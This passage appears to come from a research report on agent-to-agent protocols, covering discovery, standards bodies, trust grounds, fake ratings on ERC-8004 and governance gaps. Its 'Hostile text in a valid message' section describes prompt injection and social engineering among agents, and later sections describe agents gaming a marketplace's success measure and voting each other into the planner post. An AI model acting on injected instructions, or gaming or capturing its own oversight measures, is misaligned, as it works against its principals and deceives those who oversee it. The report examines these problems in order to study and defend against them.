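The server order used a supplier whose website the buyer already knew. A2A also allows an agent to get cards from a registry, but the specification does not define how a registry should work. Other protocols compete to fill this gap and several more. Branscombe (2026) surveys them in *The protocol proliferation problem*, and each makes more sense next to the job it does:

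| Job | Protocol | Who started it |
|---|---|---|
| Use tools and data | MCP | Anthropic |
| Hand work to another agent | A2A | Google |
| Find agents and services | Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) | Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face |
| Find and identify agents | AGNTCY | Cisco |
| Buy from a merchant | Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe |
| Pay for a single request | x402 | Coinbase |
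| Carry traffic without using HTTP, the web's ordinary transport | Agent Transport Protocol (AGTP) | A separate proposal |

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) spans more than one row because it is a whole stack, with its own methods for identifying agents and letting them communicate.

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways to organise discovery. The MCP Registry is a central list, A2A lets each company host its own card, and AGNTCY spreads its directory over many computers. The operator of a central list can vet its entries but can also leave a supplier out. A company can host its own card without anyone's permission, but buyers have to know where to look. Branscombe points out that whoever controls discovery influences which services agents can find easily, or at all.

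Agents can make payments within an A2A task. According to TensorFeed, a data service that itself takes x402 payments, the seller's agent sets the task to INPUT_REQUIRED and attaches the amount, the currency and the account to pay. The buyer's agent replies with a signed payment, and the seller returns a receipt with the transaction ID. On the ordinary web, x402 follows the same sequence but requests payment with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required".

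Three protocols share the abbreviation ACP, which causes confusion. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, once a rival to A2A, merged into it in August 2025, according to Ghumare, though Branscombe still listed IBM's protocol as an option in October 2026. The merger did not affect the other two, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to programmers' editors.

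### Who writes the standards

Technology companies wrote nearly all of these protocols and later gave some of them to a shared foundation. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding organisations. The project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that already hosted MCP.

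The Agentic AI Foundation launched in December 2025 and has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Its main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as companies such as Bloomberg and Shopify, which are better known for using such technology than selling it. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) argues that moving A2A to the foundation protects the standard from a single vendor's constraints. The move makes it harder for Google to change A2A alone, but a group of large vendors could still favour designs that suit them all.

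Industry foundations differ from official standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), in which individuals can take part without joining a company consortium. A2A already uses IETF standards, including RFC 8615 for the Agent Card's fixed address and OAuth 2.0. ANP builds on decentralised identifiers, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised. Companies have thus added the layers specific to agents to general web standards from the official bodies.

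Regulators can influence those layers without writing a protocol. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, put 30 questions to companies that build or deploy agents and asked for answers by 20 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that the questions cover logs that reveal tampering, six-part agent identifiers and session isolation. If the regulator made such records compulsory, protocol designers would have a strong reason to standardise their format.

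Another group, Interoperable Context (2026), appeared on 7 December 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the productivity software company Notion published an open letter. The letter commits to standards that let people carry their documents, instructions and skills from one agent to another. These standards would help a company replace its buying agent, but not help that agent communicate with a supplier. The letter cites MCP as a foundation and does not mention A2A.

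It also makes an exception for conversation histories, memories and personalisation, which users and platforms "may reasonably expect" to stay private within one agent or platform. There are good privacy reasons for this, but the exception leaves an important source of lock-in untouched, because an agent's memory of how a company buys may be the hardest thing to rebuild elsewhere. 凤凰网's *英伟达、OpenAI、微软联手组建联盟，打破AI智能体之间的数据壁垒* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, notes that software developers can also make their products compatible without joining the group.

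### How many companies use them

MCP has the better evidence of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' tool calls through MCP in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level, after more than doubling in a month. The email service Resend passed a million MCP calls in one month. The foundation, which hosts MCP, gives no starting number for ChatGPT. One user request can also set off several calls, such as to a calendar, a chat service and a document store when preparing for a meeting, so the number of users has probably grown less than the number of calls. Still, growth on this scale is hard to explain without a large rise in real use.

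OpenAI's support for MCP matters because OpenAI competes with Anthropic, which created the protocol. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* dates that support to March 2025, when OpenAI added MCP to its software kit for building agents. Dubach also looked for the source of a popular claim that MCP helps companies deploy agents 40–60% faster, and found no survey, case study or named company behind it.

A2A's adoption is usually measured by how many organisations support it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* also reports use in production, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A into their cloud platforms. However, an organisation can back a protocol without using it, and a cloud platform can support a feature that few customers turn on. Counting supporters or platforms therefore doesn't show how many orders pass between agents of different companies.

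Some figures suggest less use of A2A, but they are narrow. In March 2026, the public registry of IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical body, listed ten agents. All ten were MCP servers and none used A2A, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's agent registry hits 10 with Amazon* (2026). The registry was only days old and covers one industry. A caption in Rijo's November article on A2A puts use at only 5 of 22 AI firms, but it does not name the firms or define use, so the figure cannot serve as an adoption rate.

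One would expect a gap between the two protocols. A company can benefit from MCP by connecting its own agent to its own database, but it benefits from A2A across company boundaries only once its trading partners also have agents. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately connected their agents.

### One standard or several?

A common standard reduces the number of connections companies have to build. If 20 buyers and 30 suppliers build a custom link for every pair, they need 600 links. With a shared protocol, each company connects once, so they need only 50. Adding another supplier takes one more connection instead of 20. Buyers can also switch suppliers more easily when the new one accepts the same messages.

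Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising software company Adform, estimates that custom links for deals with platforms that sell advertising space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). This is one executive's estimate, but if two standards remained in use and each took 50 days, a company that supported both would need 100 days, still far less than for custom links.

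Advertising has two agent protocols, AAMP and AdCP, and neither runs at scale. IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer says they overlap on 13 functions, as Rijo reports in *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says* (2026). IAB Tech Lab is behind AAMP, so it is not a neutral judge, and the companies behind AdCP also have commercial interests. AdCP's founding members include Yahoo, PubMatic and Scope3, which sell advertising technology, and each has committed staff time and $10,000 a year, according to AdExchanger's *The Ad Context Protocol Aims To Make Sense Of Agentic Ad Demand*.

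Early standardisation also has drawbacks. FIPA settled on a definition of sincerity before anyone had a way to check it. Ghumare writes that A2A has changed so much since its release that almost everything in the 2025 guides is now wrong in its details. Version 1.0 renamed operations and changed the form of messages. Ghumare recounts in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* that A2A's software kit for the JavaScript programming language did not fully support version 1.0 until four months after the specification froze. Early adopters had to rewrite their connections or run two versions side by side. These corrections would have been harder to make if A2A had been compulsory in 2025.

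Companies can also postpone choosing a protocol by using a gateway, a layer that translates between protocols. Smith (2026), in *One Agent, Every Channel*, describes Microsoft's version, which lets developers build an agent once and make it available through A2A, MCP and the messaging service Telegram, among others. A gateway lets protocols keep competing, but it cannot convey a distinction that the receiving protocol lacks. If that protocol has no equivalent of AUTH_REQUIRED, the buyer's agent may see only that the supplier has stopped. The company also depends on whoever makes the gateway.

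Many companies spread that risk. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that the median enterprise in a survey by the news site VentureBeat runs three platforms for coordinating agents, partly to avoid lock-in and partly because it does not trust any one vendor's security controls. Vendors hedge too. Microsoft backs the Agentic AI Foundation, co-wrote ARD and signed the Interoperable Context letter, so its support for a protocol is weak evidence that it expects that protocol to win.

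David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations are engaged in a "land grab". *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) uses the same phrase for protocols that range from tool access to payments and identity. Edwards runs two identity companies and so has a stake in the outcome for identity protocols.

The case for a single standard is strongest for the basic mechanics of a task. Companies gain little from having several codes for "finished" or "waiting for an answer", and IBM's decision to merge its protocol into A2A suggests that at least one rival agreed. The case is weaker for discovery, because its rules affect who gets the business. A platform that writes the search rules and also sells agents can rank its own suppliers first, much like the profit-seeking broker in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model. Buyers are better protected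 if they can search several registries and compare the results, even if their developers have to support more than one format.

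## What can correctly formatted messages not guarantee?

When a supplier's offer arrives through A2A, the buyer's software can check that the message follows the specification and that the sender holds the right credential. The buyer still needs to know what the terms mean, whether the statements are true, whether the supplier will keep its promises, and whether a language model can safely read the text.

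### Same fields, different meanings

In the coffee order from Reid and colleagues, the buyer reads the order as 18 bags for 7 March and the supplier reads it as 18 crates for 3 July. The order would pass any format check. Suppose a crate holds 12 bags. The buyer first notices a problem on 7 March, when nothing arrives, and in July it receives 216 bags and a bill for them. Neither agent gets an error message, because each acts correctly on its own reading.

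A stricter format would remove some of the ambiguity. For example, it could require the year, month and day in that order and a separate field for the unit. Words such as "deadline" and "authorised" are harder to make unambiguous. One company may use "deadline" for the day the goods leave the warehouse and another for the day they arrive. Software that checks the field can confirm only that it contains a date.

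Reid and colleagues therefore want trading partners to define such terms in their contract and to test their agents together. The contract should also settle whose interpretation applies in a dispute, since otherwise each company can insist that its own agent acted correctly.

They also propose that both agents confirm the terms before committing, which helps only if the confirmation restates the terms in a different form. Two agents that both confirm "03-07-2026" and "18" still disagree about the order, whereas "18 crates, arriving on Friday 3 July" would expose the mistake. But a supplier that profits from an ambiguous unit has little reason to clarify it. Reid and colleagues note that the security organisation OWASP treats such differences in meaning as a weakness that a hostile agent could exploit.

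### Five grounds for believing a claim

A buyer that understands an offer perfectly may still doubt it. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare the grounds on which one agent can trust another. Applied to the server purchase, five of them look like this:

| Ground for trust | Example | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | The supplier's Agent Card lists its skills | Almost none | Nobody has checked it |
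| Signed credential | An auditor certifies the supplier | Auditors, and a way to withdraw certificates | The auditor is careless or the certificate is out of date |
| Cryptographic proof | The supplier proves which program computed its price | Computing time, special hardware and a precise specification | The program itself may be unfair |
| Stake | The supplier deposits money that it loses if it cheats | Locked-up capital and someone to judge disputes | Cheating earns more than the deposit or goes unnoticed |
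| Reputation | Earlier customers rate the supplier | Time to build a record | Customers are fake, or the supplier cheats once on a large order |

A signature on an Agent Card shows that nobody altered the card on its way to the buyer, but the card's claims can still be false. This can happen even when the supplier doesn't intend to deceive, because a language model may overstate its own abilities.

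An agent that relies on a credential has to trust whoever issued it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A certificate that is easy to get is most useful to companies that customers would otherwise distrust.

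Cryptographic proof requires less trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The buyer could prove that it has enough money for an $18,000 order without disclosing that it could spend $20,000. It could also support its claim that a rival quoted $16,500 by showing the rival's digital signature on the quote, although the signature would not prove that the rival intended to honour the price. But there may be no record the buyer could use to prove its claim that it needs the servers by Friday.

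A deposit deters cheating only if it is large enough. In the server purchase, an agent that misleads an honest partner earns an extra $1,000. A $3,000 deposit deters this if the chance of losing it is above one third. On an order 25 times the usual size, cheating earns an extra $25,000, so with a one-third chance of losing the deposit, it would have to exceed $75,000. Few small suppliers could lock up that much, so requiring large deposits favours rich companies. A deposit also does not deter an attacker that is willing to lose it.

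Hu and Rong's sixth ground, constraint, limits the damage an agent can do whether or not it is honest, for example by capping its spending. They recommend combining the six grounds based on what is at risk. In their scheme, self-description is enough for a public price enquiry, a small reversible purchase needs a signed instruction and perhaps a small deposit, and a large transfer needs proof, which reputation can never replace. They compared the grounds by reasoning and took no measurements, so their work cannot establish which combination works best.

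Existing protocols combine some of these grounds. A2A uses self-description, ordinary web certificates and login tokens. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, adds a signed "mandate" that records what the user has authorised, such as a spending cap. A merchant can then verify that the agent had permission to buy, but not that it understood what the user wanted.

### Ratings that anyone can buy

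ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, provides a public test of reputation. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep, which makes past entries very hard to alter. The standard adds three registries to protocols such as A2A: one for agents' identities, one for ratings and one for independent checks of agents' work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. By then, the registry for independent checks was not yet operating on any of the three.

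| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are therefore placeholders. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity.

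The ratings have the same defect as the coffee order. Reviewers choose their own labels and scales. Some scores labeled "review" run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, so a score of 4 may be excellent or terrible. Some entries are revenue in dollars rather than ratings.

The standard's built-in summary averages these numbers, which lets a single reviewer decide the result. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of

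(*n* + 1) × target − *n* × *m*

moves the average to any chosen target. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 helps, but an agent with four ratings averaging 80 would still need only four perfect scores to reach 90. The median agent needed just one. On Base, that one rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent in the researchers' payment data had received $0.70. These sums are tiny, and Xiong, Li and colleagues did not test whether false ratings had caused any losses.

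At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid or used the agent. The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. To find such accounts, the researchers looked for reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. This is indirect evidence, since one exchange or platform may fund many unrelated users. But the largest groups of accounts with a shared source also rated many agents with the same scores and labels, which suggests automation. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised scores on Ethereum and lowered them on BNB Smart Chain.

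Xiong, Li and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, and ratings tied to a real payment. Someone who controls two accounts could still pay from one to the other and lose only the fee, so the researchers also want to limit the influence of each person or company, however many accounts it has.

### Why identity has to lead back to a principal

Reputation deters cheating only if a bad record is expensive to abandon. The prospect of losing $20,000 of future trade would outweigh a $1,000 gain from cheating, but a supplier can avoid that loss if it can register again under a new name for $50 and buyers treat newcomers like everyone else. A marketplace could demand a deposit of more than $1,000 from newcomers or restrict them to small orders, but these rules would also burden honest newcomers.

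Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, shows how easy it can be to create many identities. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents and did not limit how many a person could register. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, says that Wiz gained access to the site's database and found only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Owning 88 agents is not fraud in itself, but a reputation system that counts them as 88 independent customers will produce meaningless scores.

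Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which leads to a register instead of displaying the driver's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the principal's name and disclose it only when someone has a legal claim. However, the register could still leak, and people who need anonymity, such as whistleblowers, may stop using agents.

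Knowing which company an agent belongs to is not enough to predict how the agent will behave. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an identity should also cover the agent's web address, model version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past conduct. The model version matters because a supplier may earn good ratings with one model and then replace it. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable, so a buyer can take over ratings that a previous owner earned.

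The law has a related gap. The American Arbitration Association's *identity trust and the legal foundations of agentic commerce* points out that electronic signatures and click-through agreements assume a person on the other side. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes separate layers for identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust. It is a framework for later standards and defines no message format.

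### Promises that someone enforces

A supplier with a verified identity may still change its mind after agreeing to a price. Chan and colleagues describe several commitment devices, which make a promise costly or impossible to break.

In escrow, the buyer pays the $18,000 to a third party, which releases it to the supplier when the servers arrive. The supplier knows the money exists, and the buyer knows the supplier cannot get it without delivering. Someone still has to judge whether the servers match the order, and the buyer cannot use the money in the meantime.

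An assurance contract takes effect only if enough people join, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Suppose ten companies would each gain $1,500 from a shared fraud-detection service that costs $10,000, but each would rather let the others pay. Under an assurance contract, each company can pledge $1,000 and owes it only if all ten pledge. A company that refuses ends up without the service. If all ten join, each is $500 better off, so they all have a reason to pledge.

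A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. The supplier's agent can read the program before accepting it, and neither company can stop a payment once the conditions hold. But a blockchain records only what someone enters on it. The program needs a reliable report that the right servers have arrived to release money on delivery, and a false report would also trigger the payment.

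A legal contract can cover anything a court can judge, including whether the servers are faulty, but courts are slow. The contract also has to bind the company, since an AI agent is not a legal person. Threatening the agent would be a poor substitute, because nobody knows how reliably language models respond to legal threats, and a company could shut its agent down.

Contracts did best in CoopEval, but its software enforced them for free, whereas companies would have to pay for enforcement. Stronger enforcement also makes mistakes more expensive, because an agent that misunderstands its principal can commit money that nobody can recover.

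### Hostile text in a valid message

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. A message can therefore follow the protocol exactly and still contain words meant to make the receiving agent act against its principal. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counted 506 attempts among the 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from Moltbook's first 72 hours, or about 2.2% of the content. One actor accounted for 86% of the manipulative material, so the count mainly reflects a few very active accounts. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, researcher Michael Riegler explains that people had instructed the worst agents to behave this way.

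Longer studies found that other kinds of attack were more common. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. Of the attacks it identified, 3.7% were prompt injection and 31.9% were social engineering, which works by persuasion. A filter that looks only for planted commands would therefore miss many attempts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That category is much wider than Simula's, so the higher figure doesn't show that injection became more common. All these studies count content, but an attempt does harm only if an agent acts on it.

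Verifying the sender is not enough, because a supplier's agent may unintentionally pass on hostile text it picked up elsewhere, and its signature will still be valid. Checking the text once may not be enough either. Reid and colleagues report that a flaw in Moltbook let anyone edit existing posts, so a harmless post could become dangerous after a company had vetted it. They suggest that a separate agent with no power to act should read and paraphrase outside text first. If an attack misleads that agent, the agent cannot directly make a payment or send a file.

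### Six governance functions that protocols mostly lack

Some decisions involve more than two companies, such as whether to admit a new supplier to a marketplace or suspend one that cheated. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined whether five protocols, as they stood in June 2026, define the messages that a group of agents would need for this. They looked for six functions:

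- membership, meaning rules for admitting and removing participants and giving them roles
- deliberation, with turns to speak and ways to challenge a claim
- voting, including how many must take part
- dissent, so that the record keeps minority views
- human escalation, with conditions for passing a decision to a person
- audit, meaning a record that reveals tampering and allows others to reconstruct the decision.

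A protocol gets 2 points for a function that its specification fully defines, 1 for partial coverage and 0 for none, so the maximum is 12. No protocol fully covers any function:

| Protocol | Partly covered | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Membership | 1 |
| IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Nothing | 0 |
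| ERC-8004 | Membership, audit | 2 |

None of the five includes voting, recorded dissent or escalation to a human. Agents could still send a vote as ordinary text, but without a shared definition, one company's software would have no standard way to count votes from another's.

Kang and Diponegoro chose the criteria from political theory, parliamentary procedure, research on agent societies and business regulation. They acknowledge that other traditions might produce a different list. They also chose to weight every function equally, although a buyer and a supplier negotiating a price do not need to vote, and MCP was not designed for group decision-making. The scores show what the protocols lack for collective decisions and should not be used to rank them for trade.

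The zero for human escalation depends on a strict definition. MCP lets a server ask a person for information while a tool is running, and an A2A task can wait for a person's answer. Kang and Diponegoro give no credit for this because neither specification defines when a decision must go to a person. By contrast, *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes human escalation in what A2A offers.

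Several details in the gap analysis also need checking against the specifications. It refers to "MCP v1.1", although its own reference identifies MCP's versions by date. It describes Agent Cards as JSON-LD, a format for linked data, whereas Hu and Rong describe them as ordinary JSON. It treats ACP as a separate protocol, although ACP had already merged into A2A. The claim that ACP has message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering also needs checking, because ACP's point for deliberation depends on it. Corrections could change some of the partial scores, but they would not add voting to any protocol.

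### Extend the protocols, add a layer, or leave it to contracts?

One remedy is to extend existing protocols. A2A lets developers define additional data, operations and task states, so they could add votes or escalation rules without changing the core. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed a governance extension by June 2026, but they estimated that extensions could narrow the gap within 6 to 12 months. This forecast has little support because their evidence of speed is mistaken. They write that ERC-8004 added reputation about six months after Hu and Rong had identified its absence, but Hu and Rong's November 2025 paper already describes ERC-8004's reputation registry.

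Kang and Diponegoro prefer a separate governance layer above the protocols. MCP connects an agent to tools, so it would be awkward to use for group decisions. A blockchain is too slow and expensive for live discussion. With a common layer, a group could keep the same rules for voting and appeals even if its members used different protocols. But the companies would have to agree on those rules, and someone would have to run the layer.

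Xiong, Liu and colleagues also separate communication from governance, but they spread governance over several places. They divide agent networks into protocols, the systems that run agents, and the services that companies offer with them. A protocol can describe what a tool does and how to call it. The company's own system controls whether a particular agent may call it at a given time, for instance through a gateway that checks each request. They add that A2A's opacity makes it harder to find faults and assign liability, so companies will need more detailed records than the protocol guarantees.

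Other matters may be best left to contracts and platforms. Two companies with a standing agreement can define "delivery", name an arbitrator and require their agents to keep records without waiting for a standards body. Platforms do not cover everything, however. According to Kang and Diponegoro, Amazon's AgentCore service provides a registry, access controls and activity logs, but it does not rate how agents behave or check that they can do what they advertise.

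There are good reasons to keep the protocols minimal. Hu and Rong say A2A is easy to adopt because it leaves discovery, vetting and risk policy to the companies that use it. A hospital's agents need stricter credentials and more human supervision than agents in a game, and a protocol that imposed the hospital's rules on everyone would lose many users. Rules built into a protocol are also hard to correct, as FIPA's unverifiable definition of sincerity showed.

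ERC-8004 shows the risk of this approach. Its designers also kept it minimal, expecting others to build services that filter out false reviewers, and warned users not to rely on unfiltered averages. By May 2026, the unreliable ratings were public but the expected reviewer-reputation systems did not exist.

Minimal protocols are therefore safer between companies that already have a contract than between strangers. For strangers, a protocol could at least standardise the facts that any outside judge would need, such as the unit of a quantity, the scale of a rating and a reference to the payment behind it. Companies can agree on these standards even if they disagree about who should be expelled from a marketplace.

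## How can a system stay stable while its agents adapt?

A marketplace has to work for years, while its agents change their behaviour as they gain experience or as companies replace their models. This can upset the marketplace in two ways. Agents can learn to exploit fixed rules, so the operator has to keep revising the rules. Many similar agents can also react to the same signal at once and overload whatever they all choose, even if they all follow the rules.

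### Rules that respond to the agents

Suppose the server marketplace catches only half of all misstatements. Its $1,500 fine then averages $750 per misstatement, less than the $1,000 an agent gains, so the marketplace raises the fine to $2,200, which averages $1,100. Then the agents discover that the marketplace can rarely check claims about internal deadlines. They limit their misstatements to these claims, the marketplace catches only a quarter of them, and the average fine drops to $550. Misstating is profitable again until the marketplace improves its checks or raises the fine above $4,000.

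Adaptive mechanism design organises this contest as a loop with two levels. The designer sets a rule, such as a tax or a reward. The agents try out responses until they find nothing better. The designer then compares the result with earlier ones and revises the rule. Formally, the designer looks for the rules *r* that maximise

*W*(*r*, *b*(*r*)),

where *W* is the designer's measure of success and *b*(*r*) is the set of actions that the agents settle on under those rules. Each agent picks its action to maximise its own gain, given the rules and what the others do. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. In a VCG auction, the designer can work out from theory how agents should bid. In the adaptive loop, the designer learns the response by watching it.

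### A tax planner and a hundred workers

The AI Economist, an early system of this kind, trained one neural network to set taxes and another to play the taxpayers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still treats it as the main conceptual reference for two-level design. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced both networks with language models. Its 100 simulated workers, all running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, choose how many hours to work. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket and returns the revenue to everyone in equal shares. Each model adapts by reading a text record of what has worked so far, without being retrained.

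The planner's measure of success adds up the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income before tax, so low earners count for more. How close the planner came to the best attainable score depended on how long it left each set of rates in place:

| Steps between tax changes | Share of the best attainable welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

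Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust fully to new tax rates, so a planner that changed the rates after 8 steps evaluated each tax when workers had barely begun to adjust. Extra attempts do not explain the improvement, because the planner with the longest tax year made the fewest changes, about 23.

With the seven US federal tax brackets, the planner's rates scored 93% higher than the actual US rates. A systematic search around the planner's solution scored 114% higher than the US rates, so the language model found most of the available gain. But the planner had access to the distribution of the workers' utilities. A marketplace operator lacks this information because companies do not tell it how much they gained from each deal.

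An operator may also lack the power to tax. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) describes a designer that does not change the payoffs. This designer is a separate language model that can add general rules to the players' instructions, change how many rounds they talk, and potentially change who talks to whom.

Long waits between rule changes give agents more time to exploit loopholes. If the operator waits 128 rounds between changes and an agent finds a loophole in round 10, the loophole stays open for another 118. The operator has to wait long enough to measure how agents respond to a change while still acting soon enough to limit the damage. The mix of agents may also change during the wait, as it did when CoopEval's simulation replaced low scorers. Testing a rule on simulated agents first would save time, but the survey of reinforcement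 learning warns that models trained to imitate people's responses are not robust to opponents who expect to be modelled.

### How agents can game the measure of success

In the example of the fines, suppose the marketplace judges its rules by how many misstatements it catches. At first, every agent misstates and the checks catch half, so the marketplace records misstatements by 50% of agents. After the agents switch to claims that are harder to check, it records 25%, though every agent is still misstating. An operator that trusts this figure would think dishonesty had halved and might even lower the fine.

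Workers could manipulate the tax planner's measure in similar ways. The measure divides each worker's utility by its income, so a worker that could hide half its income would double its weight in the total. The simulation records income directly, but a marketplace often has to rely on what companies report. In another version of the experiment, a worker's utility drops sharply if its own language model judges the tax unsatisfactory. A strategic worker could pull the planner towards a low rate by declaring itself dissatisfied with anything higher.

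Agents can also take control of whoever applies the measure. When Karten and colleagues let three workers elect the planner, two of them repeatedly voted each other into the post, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. In a marketplace, the largest traders might gain similar influence over the committee that sets the fines.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that financial firms also tend to game the stress tests regulators use to check their resilience. They expect AI companies to have similar room to manipulate what they disclose. An operator is safer relying on a measure that is hard to fake, such as late deliveries or random audit results, and should use a different measure to set fines.

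### Two suppliers and a crowd of buyers

Updating the rules doesn't help much when the trouble comes from timing. Suppose two suppliers sell the same servers, and each has to charge more as it gets busier. Each charges $16,000 plus $4,000 times its market share, so both charge $18,000 when they split the market evenly. Supplier A starts with 60% of the customers and charges $18,400, while B charges $17,600.

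If every buyer's agent now chooses B, the cheaper supplier, B's price jumps to $20,000. In the next round they all choose A, and the same thing happens there. Each agent chose the lower price it saw, but they all pay $2,000 more than they would if they split evenly between the two suppliers.

Now suppose that only a tenth of the dearer supplier's customers move each round. A's share of the market develops like this:

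| Round | All customers of the dearer supplier move | A tenth of them move |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 0% | 54% |
| 2 | 100% | 48.6% |
| 3 | 0% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 100% | 48.4% |
| Long run | between 0% and 100% | between 47.4% and 52.6% |

The market still swings, but only by about five percentage points, and buyers pay just $6 more on average than at an even split. In general, if a fraction *m* of the more expensive supplier's customers move each round, the swing settles at *m*/(2 − *m*). The swing is 33 points when 50% of them move and 0.5 points when 1% move. Its size doesn't depend on how steeply prices rise, because the agents react only to which supplier is cheaper.

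Reid and colleagues expect this pattern in markets such as insurance and retail energy, where a few sellers offer near-identical services. A small price cut attracts a rush of consumers' agents, the seller raises its price in response, and the agents move to the next provider.

### Fifty language models on two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested almost the same problem. Each day, 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents on it, so an even split takes 60 minutes. Every agent knew its own recent travel times, and the researchers varied the daily message that all of them received:

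| Daily message | What the agents did | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly all changed roads every day | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | Swung back and forth less widely | 71 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's emptier road | Stayed close to an even split | 64 minutes |
| The same, plus a warning that others may switch to it | Nearly all stayed on the crowded road | 95 minutes |

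With no message, one group's split went from 21–29 to 29–21, and then to 2–48. This is the swing from the supplier example, and it happened even though the agents saw no common report.

The warning stopped the swing but left nearly everyone in a jam. The agents mostly explained that they avoided the empty road because they expected others to switch to it, and this kept it empty. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved about 69 minutes by switching alone, so the pattern was not a Nash equilibrium, but it lasted for all 100 rounds that Ezaki and colleagues ran.

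Unlike the agents, twelve groups of 20 people stayed near an even split between the roads when given the same kinds of message. When people shared the roads with agents, they increasingly took the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, a gap that the group average would hide. The jam also depended on the model. Claude Haiku, Gemini, and GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning mode on all moved in the same direction without locking onto one road.

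### Following the crowd

Drivers are worse off on a crowded road, but a buyer may see a supplier's popularity as a sign of quality. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied how popularity affects choices, using 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent in turn picked four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some groups saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song.

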